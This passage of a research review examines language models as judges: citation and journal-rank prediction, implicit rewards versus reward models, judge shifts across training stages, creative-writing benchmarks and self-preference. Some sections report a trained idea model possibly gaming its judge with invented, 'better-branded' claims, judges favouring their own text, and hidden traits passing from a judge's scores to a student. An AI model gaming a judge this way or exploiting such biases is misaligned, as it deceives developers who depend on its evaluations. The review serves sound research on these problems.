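Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journal rank as the label instead of citation counts. They object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unknown to reviewers when they decide whether to accept a paper. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers, and each paper was given its journal's tier. A language model wrote a short description of each paper's research question and approach, leaving out the results.

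The researchers used SFT to train separate models for each field on about 2,100 to 5,600 examples. Each model learns to name the tier of a single description, so the training uses no pairs. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, while two leading general models averaged 31% and 34%. In management, the best trained model scored 59.2%, while a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, excluding papers with tied votes.

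Gong and colleagues attribute the high score in psychology to the field's standardised way of presenting research. Another possibility is that the models learned which subjects go with which journals. In management, for example, *Strategic Management Journal* is in the top tier, so a model could place a description of corporate strategy there without assessing its quality. The researchers argue against surface cues because untrained models score near chance. But untrained models haven't learned which subjects go with which tier in this data, so their low scores don't rule out such cues.

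The weak transfer between fields fits this explanation. The four models trained on management averaged 32.4% to 37.9% in the other seven fields, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% in their own. Three of the four did worse than the better of the two general models, which had no training on these labels. However, standards might also differ between fields, which would limit transfer even if the models had learned to judge quality.

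Training transferred better to a new format. GPT-4.1, trained only to name tiers, picked the higher-tier management paper in 84.3% of 300 pairs, up from 76.0% before training. It is fairer to compare the citation judge's gains with this 8.3-point gain than with the scores on the four-tier task.

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning, similar to the method behind the citation judge. In management it reached 40.3%, well below every model trained by SFT. They suggest that this kind of judgement is easier to learn from examples than from explicit reasoning. However, their comparison covered one field and one reinforcement learning design. Tong and colleagues did not compare their judge with one trained by SFT on the same pairs, so it is unclear which method works better for citations.

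Journal rank still has some of the problems of citations, because in seven of the eight fields the researchers checked the experts' tiers against the journals' citation statistics. It also gives every paper in a journal the same label, regardless of quality.

### When researchers disagree

Citation counts and journal tiers combine the choices of many people, but individual researchers want different things from a research idea. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms compared proposals. Each made 15 comparisons to train the system and 10 to test it.

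The system scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. These scores are the same for everyone, but each researcher $u$ has a personal set of weights $w_u$. If $x$ lists the differences between the scores of proposals A and B, the system predicts that the researcher will prefer A when

$$w_u \cdot x + \text{adjustments} > 0$$

where the adjustments come from rules for particular kinds of proposal. Suppose A leads by 2 points on novelty and trails by 1 on generality, and no rule applies. A researcher who weights the two criteria equally gets 2 − 1 = 1 and prefers A. One who gives generality three times the weight gets 2 − 3 = −1 and prefers B. Two of the seven researchers did make opposite choices on the same pairs. A judge that gives everyone the same verdict has to be wrong for one of them.

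The full system scored 0.693 on the test comparisons. This score counts a comparison as correct only if the system gets it right in both orders, and it gives more weight to choices the researchers were confident about. The best alternative scored 0.642, and putting the researcher's earlier choices into a prompt scored 0.479. But most of the 0.693 came from the general model of preferences that the system started from, which scored 0.680 before it was given any of a researcher's choices.

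Fan and colleagues also started the system from the citation judge. After the same personal feedback, the system scored 0.644, compared with 0.667 when it started from a judge that graded proposals by a rubric. With only 70 test comparisons in all, each score would typically vary by at least 0.05 by chance, so these results don't show which starting point is better. The disagreement between researchers is stronger evidence that no single label captures research quality for everyone.

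### Effects on general abilities

Tong and colleagues tested the judges' other abilities on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and factual recall. The 30B judge's scores changed by −1.5 to +0.4 points, with an average of −0.2, and the 4B judge's by −0.5 to +0.6. Learning to predict citations thus had little effect on these scores, whereas in *JudgeRLVR*, training on mathematical verdicts alone raised average scores in other subjects by 3.3 points.

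Results for other models varied more. The 7B Qwen2.5 judge lost 5.6 points on GPQA, a science test, while the Llama judge gained 7.2 on MMLU-Pro. That gain is weak evidence of better judgement, because the Llama judge did not improve on GPQA and no other model had a similar gain on MMLU-Pro. The Llama judge may instead have become better at giving answers in the required format.

These benchmarks don't test whether a model can propose research, the ability closest to judging it. Tong and colleagues do not report whether the judges propose better ideas after training. Their experiment on ideas instead uses the judge's verdicts to train another model, so it tests transfer through a training signal.

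### Training a model to propose ideas

The idea model takes the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. For each of 4,000 papers, it produced eight ideas, and the 4B citation judge compared every idea with the other seven. An idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so one that beat five of the others earned 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then raised the probability of ideas with higher rewards.

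As a control, the researchers repeated the training with rewards from the untrained 4B model. This separates the benefit of training the judge from the benefit of optimising ideas for any language model's scores. They then compared ideas from each trained version of the 30B model with ideas from the model before training, using 200 papers from each period. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

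| Judge that gave the rewards | Wins, papers from January to July 2025 | Wins, papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B model trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |

On the earlier papers, the win rate was 81.5% with rewards from the trained judge and 73.0% with rewards from the untrained one. Training the judge therefore added only 8.5 points there, and 12.5 points on the later papers. Each difference has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the first is only just larger than chance would explain and the second is well above that. This is fairly good evidence that citation training made the judge a better source of rewards, as long as the win rates measure better ideas.

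The grading of the ideas is the weakest part of the experiment. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro graded them by majority vote, using the same prompt as the judge that gave the rewards. The prompt asked which of two papers would have more citations. Their majority vote was right on 84.4% of real pairs in the citation test, which supports their use as graders of published papers. But the abstracts they graded here describe studies that nobody has done. One winning abstract reports invented improvements in mathematics, coding and scientific problem solving, and Gemini 3 Pro preferred it partly because the idea was "better-branded". Training could have taught the model to write more attractive claims without improving the research behind them.

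The three graders also generated their own ideas for comparison. Against these, the 30B model's average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, though its win rate against Gemini 3 Pro was still only 43.0%.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) warns that a judge that sees only the finished text may reward an idea for leaving out earlier work, because the text doesn't show whether anyone checked its claims against that work. In the paper's pilot study, a judge treated a citation as a sign that the idea lacked originality. Other researchers already use the 30B citation judge to measure quality, however. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports how often the judge predicts that a generated proposal will receive more citations than a funded one.

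Kale and colleagues used their citation-trained reward model in a similar way. Their idea-generating model's score rose from 30.7% to 51.7% on a measure that compared generated ideas with real ones for the same goal. SFT on descriptions of real ideas lowered the score to 26.6%, so exposure to published ideas does not explain the gain. The scores are again based on judgements of text, not on completed studies.

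Tong and colleagues did not carry out any of the ideas, which matters because earlier work by Si and colleagues found that the initial advantage of model-written ideas narrowed once researchers carried them out. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead compared ideas with what researchers went on to do. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025, then checked how well the proposals matched papers from 2026. On average, the proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as closely as those papers matched each other. The models often found the right problems but rarely the specific approaches that people pursued.

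A proposal that matches no published paper could still be a good idea that everyone missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. Proposals with no counterpart among the human papers received the worst reviews, and the models' proposals scored furthest below the human papers on expected chance of success. The same kind of review could compare ideas from the two versions of Tong and colleagues' 30B model, one rewarded by the trained judge and the other by the untrained judge.

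## Whether tuning how a model writes changes how it judges

Developers usually tune a model on text pairs to change what it writes, but many then also use the tuned model as a judge. They can score text with its implicit reward, which is computed from its own probabilities, or prompt it for a verdict.

### Implicit rewards compared with reward models

The usual alternative to an implicit reward is a separate reward model. Developers build one from a language model, which turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into an internal state $h(x,y)$, a long list of numbers. The reward model multiplies this list by learned weights $u$, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

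$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

A reward model and an implicit reward can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. Any difference in accuracy then comes from how they calculate the score.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one collection of preferences and tested on that collection and several others. On new pairs from the training collection, the reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is effectively a tie. On the other collections, it was more accurate more than 90% of the time, but only by 3% on average and 7% at most.

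The gap affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each type of score to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO. A 2-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer test, gives a similar result. It pairs each question with four answers in different styles and with prompts that each call for one of those answers. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. The 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tülu 3 project picked the better-suited answer in 62.7% of pairs, and the implicit reward of the project's DPO model did so in 55.4%. Guessing would give 50%.

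### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their reliance on the exact words in a response. In their clearest experiment, they wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained small models to prefer agreement. The reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards ranked agreement higher only about 2% of the time.

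A small example shows how an implicit reward can miss a synonym. Suppose a model can give four one-word answers, and DPO trains it to prefer "Yes" to "No". If its internal states stay fixed, training raises the model's score for "Yes", lowers its score for "No" by the same amount, and leaves the other two scores alone. The probabilities then rescale to sum to one. Here training has multiplied the weight of "Yes" by four and divided that of "No" by four:

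| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.69 | +0.83 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.56 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.03 | −1.95 |
| Nope | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.56 |

The implicit reward is beta times the last column. It ranks "Yes" far above "No" but gives "Sure" and "Nope" the same score. A reward model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" because the internal states for "Yes" and "Sure" are probably similar, so a weight that favours one also favours the other.

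Razin and colleagues prove this result for one-token responses and fixed internal states. In longer responses, the effect can be worse than a tie, because training that raises the reward of one word can lower the reward of another if each is likely in the other's place. This would explain why the implicit rewards ranked the reworded responses backwards.

The researchers also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

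| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (UltraFeedback) | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

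After training on mathematics, the implicit rewards were almost perfect on familiar material but close to chance on mathematics from another source. After training on chat, however, they judged mathematics and code about ten points better than the reward models did. Implicit rewards therefore do not always generalise worse, since they can still judge well on a new subject even though they do badly when the wording changes. Lin and colleagues may have missed this advantage because their tests did not cover mathematics or code.

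### Learning to judge without learning to write

Some researchers had suggested another reason for the weakness: a model with an implicit reward has to learn to produce good answers to score them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Given a network of points and lines, the task is to find a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, its implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a reward model. But the trained Pythia-1B produced no valid routes itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

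A model can learn to judge answers perfectly and still almost never write a right one. Its implicit reward can rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ without the total probability of right answers rising by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 148, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a right answer can end with a chance of only about 1.5 in ten million.

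This is unusually direct evidence that a model's judging and writing abilities can diverge, even when it is trained on text pairs. However, routes through a network are very different from ordinary prose, which a model already has a fair chance of writing well.

### Following two families through training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested how each stage of training changes a model's verdicts. Preference tuning tends to make a model's writing more uniform, and they asked whether it also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it judges. A judge with that preference would mark down originality in other models' work.

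The seven models came from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, chosen because their developers had released a copy of the model from each training stage. All have 7 billion parameters. OLMo-2 has a pretrained base model, an SFT version, a DPO version and a final version trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr has the base model Mistral-7B, an SFT version and a DPO version. Each model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

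The researchers measured how predictable a story was by using the other family's base model to compute the probability of each token given the ones before it. The surprise score is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Zephyr's base model averaged 2.105, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% per token. After SFT, the average was 1.581, or about 21% per token.

For the judging test, each model compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers read off the probability that it would answer "A" or "B" and averaged over both orders. They then fitted a formula for $p$, the probability of picking story 1 over story 2:

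$$p = a + b\,(s_1 - s_2) + c\,(\log \ell_1 - \log \ell_2)$$

Here $s$ is a story's surprise score and $\ell$ is its length. For this test, the surprise score comes from the base model in the same family as the model that wrote the story. A negative $b$ means the judge prefers the more predictable story, and a positive $c$ means it prefers the longer one.

| Model | As a writer: surprise score of its stories | As a judge: $b$ when asked which story is better |
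|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 1.915 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2, SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2, DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 |
| Zephyr, base | 2.105 | +0.024 |
| Zephyr, SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 |
| Zephyr, DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 |

Training made both families' writing more predictable, and nearly all of this change happened during SFT rather than DPO. The judges hardly changed: OLMo-2's slope moved from −0.057 to −0.069, and the stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 in surprise score, so the final judge's chance of picking the more predictable story rose by only about half a percentage point. Zephyr's judge shifted toward less predictable stories. The researchers repeated the analysis with surprise scores from the judge's own base model, and no trained judge's preference for predictability grew by as much as one percentage point on an average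 pair.

Ten prompts are too few to rule out a somewhat larger effect. Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit of the effect at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base judge had a total preference of about 2.5 points, so that preference could have doubled without the study detecting it.

Another problem is that the two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training. Models from later stages write more predictably, so a judge that prefers their stories for their polish would appear to prefer predictability. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of the slopes changed sign. They then used Zephyr's final model to try to produce stories that differed only in predictability. Asking for improbable stories did not make them less predictable. Sampling at a higher temperature did, but some of the stories became incoherent.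 In one, a river that had not existed for centuries was also missing from the map because someone had erased it. Pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability also included incoherent ones, so the researchers never ran the judges on these pairs.

### Judges that choose scrambled stories

Before interpreting any verdicts, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each model could judge stories. They paired 60 intact stories with copies containing the same words in random order, and asked each model to pick the better story and, separately, the more creative one. To pass, a model had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of the pairs, with a margin of error that excluded the 50% expected from guessing.

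| Judge | Picked the intact story as better | Picked the intact story as more creative |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, DPO | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and all five trained models failed. OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text in 87% of pairs, and its DPO judge chose it in 60%.

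The researchers suggest that Zephyr's SFT judge treats "creative" as "unusual", which would make scrambled text the most creative. Putting the question in the models' usual chat format made no difference, but changing "creative" to "better" restored the SFT judges' accuracy. The original "better" prompt contained a grammatical mistake ("more better"), but both SFT judges also passed when it was corrected.

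This check is easy to pass, because fully scrambled text is much easier to spot than the few swapped words in Pokharel and Agrawal's passages. The judges also did poorly on another of the study's checks, which paired a story that fitted the prompt with one that answered a different prompt. They chose the fitting story as the better one only 50% to 70% of the time.

Training also made the judges more sensitive to length. When OLMo-2's base judge was asked for the more creative story, doubling a story's length raised its chance of being picked by about 0.3 percentage points (a slope of 0.005 on the difference in log length, which is 0.69 for a doubling). For the final judge, the increase was about 7 points (slope 0.108). Zephyr's increase grew from about 8 points to 14 (slopes 0.121 and 0.202).

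The pattern depends on the question, however. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges also came to favour longer stories more strongly, but OLMo-2's came to favour shorter ones more strongly, as the slope moved from −0.069 to −0.158. Stories were limited to 220 tokens, and some stopped mid-sentence. The longest were the most likely to be unfinished, so OLMo-2's preference for shorter stories may partly have been a reasonable preference for complete ones.

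The order of the two texts also affected judgements more after training. When the models judged creativity, the average disagreement between a judge's probabilities in the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. Training on how to write therefore changed how these models judged, but the clearest changes were for the worse. This resembles the results in mathematics, where training the smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their ability to check solutions.

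### Judging creative writing

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested only 7-billion-parameter models. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Correctness* that much larger models also judge creative writing poorly. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025, contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres such as fiction, poetry and advertising. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, then had trained annotators score the rest for creativity and style. At least two of three annotators had to agree on which text in each pair was better.

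Fourteen language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges without special training and agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Seven specialised reward models averaged 58.2%.

| Type of judge | Models | Average or range |
|---|---|---|
| General language models | 14 | 53.9% |
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.7% |
| Reward models that reason in writing first | 3 | 50.3–81.8% |

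The advantage of specialised training therefore comes entirely from the reward models that reason before judging, and mainly from one of them. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, built on a different base model, scored 56.8% and 50.3%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. But reasoning didn't help the general models much. o3 set to reason at length scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not, scored 68.7%.

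The general models averaged near 50%, but that doesn't mean they were all guessing. On 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%. Chance would typically shift a score by only about 2 points, so this suggests that o3 tended to prefer writing the annotators liked less. These scores are from 2025 models and may not hold for current ones.

Length may still affect the results, although the researchers tried to remove pairs that differed greatly in length. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. The published scores for reward models may also contain an error, because two quite different models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

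General judges may struggle partly because people can't fully describe what they like. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected human choices about 2.8 million texts, such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They trained one set of models directly on these choices and another on scores for written criteria that a language model or a program could apply. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of what the directly trained models could predict. In a group of fields that includes creative writing and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%.

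Written criteria therefore miss more in creative writing, but they still capture most of what a trained model can predict. So the difficulty of putting taste into words can't alone explain why some judges score barely above 50%. Those judges may also be applying the wrong criteria or weighting them wrongly. The directly trained models have a weakness too, because the votes and prizes they learn from partly reflect popularity, as citations do.

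### Recognising and preferring one's own text

The judges in the twin study read only the other family's stories, so the study could not test whether a model favours its own writing. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (August 2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues tested the closely related question of whether teaching a model to recognise its own text makes it prefer that text.

A model's ability to recognise its own text is hard to separate from its ability to judge quality, even before any training. When asked which of two texts they had written, models tended to choose the one they judged better. A strong model can therefore appear to recognise its own text when it is paired with a weaker model's, just by picking the better answer.

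The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SFT, not DPO. The training taught the models to judge who wrote a text and gave them no practice in writing. In the pairwise version, each model saw one of its own answers and one by another model, and learned to pick its own. When the researchers then asked which answer was of higher quality, the rate at which a model chose its own rose by a median of 0.25, or 25 percentage points. When models judged texts one at a time, the median rise was 0.07.

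Some of this rise could come from the nearly identical wording of the two questions, since a model that had just learned to pick its own text may have kept doing so when the question changed. In a harder test, the models ranked their own AlpacaEval answers among those of several others. After pairwise training on ordinary conversations, gpt-oss-20b moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average and Qwen3 by 0.45. The effect was weaker and less consistent after other kinds of training, and Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions.

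As a control, St. Amand and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to claim Qwen3's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen3's answers 1.14 places higher. They trained Qwen3 to claim the text of the larger gpt-oss-120b, and it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Each model's preference followed the text it had learned to claim, which would not have happened if the training had only made the models better at noticing style.

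Training on one kind of judgement did transfer to another here, but the effect is unwanted because the new preference depends on who wrote the text, regardless of its quality. The researchers did not measure whether the rankings became less accurate, so it is unknown how much this would harm a developer who relies on such a judge. They warn that models might acquire the same bias by accident from training on related tasks.

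### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

A model can also pick up biases from the judge that scores its training texts. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) tested an extreme case in which the texts contain no visible trace of the bias. A small model, the student, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal, such as elephants. The student never saw this prompt and could not write the animal's name. It was trained with GRPO, using the judge's log-probability for each list as the reward.

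Each run had a partner with the same starting point and a judge that loved a different animal. If the two students ended with different preferences between the animals, the difference must have come from the judges' scores. The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals:

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Transfer established, with a 5% false-discovery rate | 17 |
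| Borderline | 1 |
| Transfer not established | 28 |
| Excluded because the starting model broke the format too often | 2 |

When the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested, which is good evidence that the scores transmitted the trait. But the effects were small. A typical effect was a change of about 7% in the relative probability of the two animals' names, and there was only weak evidence that the students answered differently when asked.

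Transfer also depended on the judge and the student being closely related. The researchers did not establish transfer in any of the 46 usable combinations with judges from the other model family. They also found none in the 16 combinations they tried with 8-billion-parameter judges, even when the judge came from the student's own family. The other judges' scores reflected their favourite animals, but those judges favoured different lists, which did not move the student's preference in the same way.

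The same method can pass on less harmless traits. In twelve further combinations, one judge preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers and its partner preferred polite, gentle or neutral ones. By the end of training, the researchers had established transfer in the judge's direction in four combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The students' implied choices between answers shifted toward the judge's preferences by at most one percentage point in any combination.

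These scores are closely related to the implicit reward. In one combination, Kim and Choi subtracted the starting model's log-probability from the judge's, which makes the score an implicit reward with beta at 1, and the trait still passed to the student. It also passed in two combinations when they replaced the scores with ranks, so a judge that only ranks texts might transfer a trait too. However, all their judges scored text by its probability, and judges that state verdicts may behave differently. The judge in Tan and colleagues' pretraining runs was also a larger model than the writer, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer in that arrangement.
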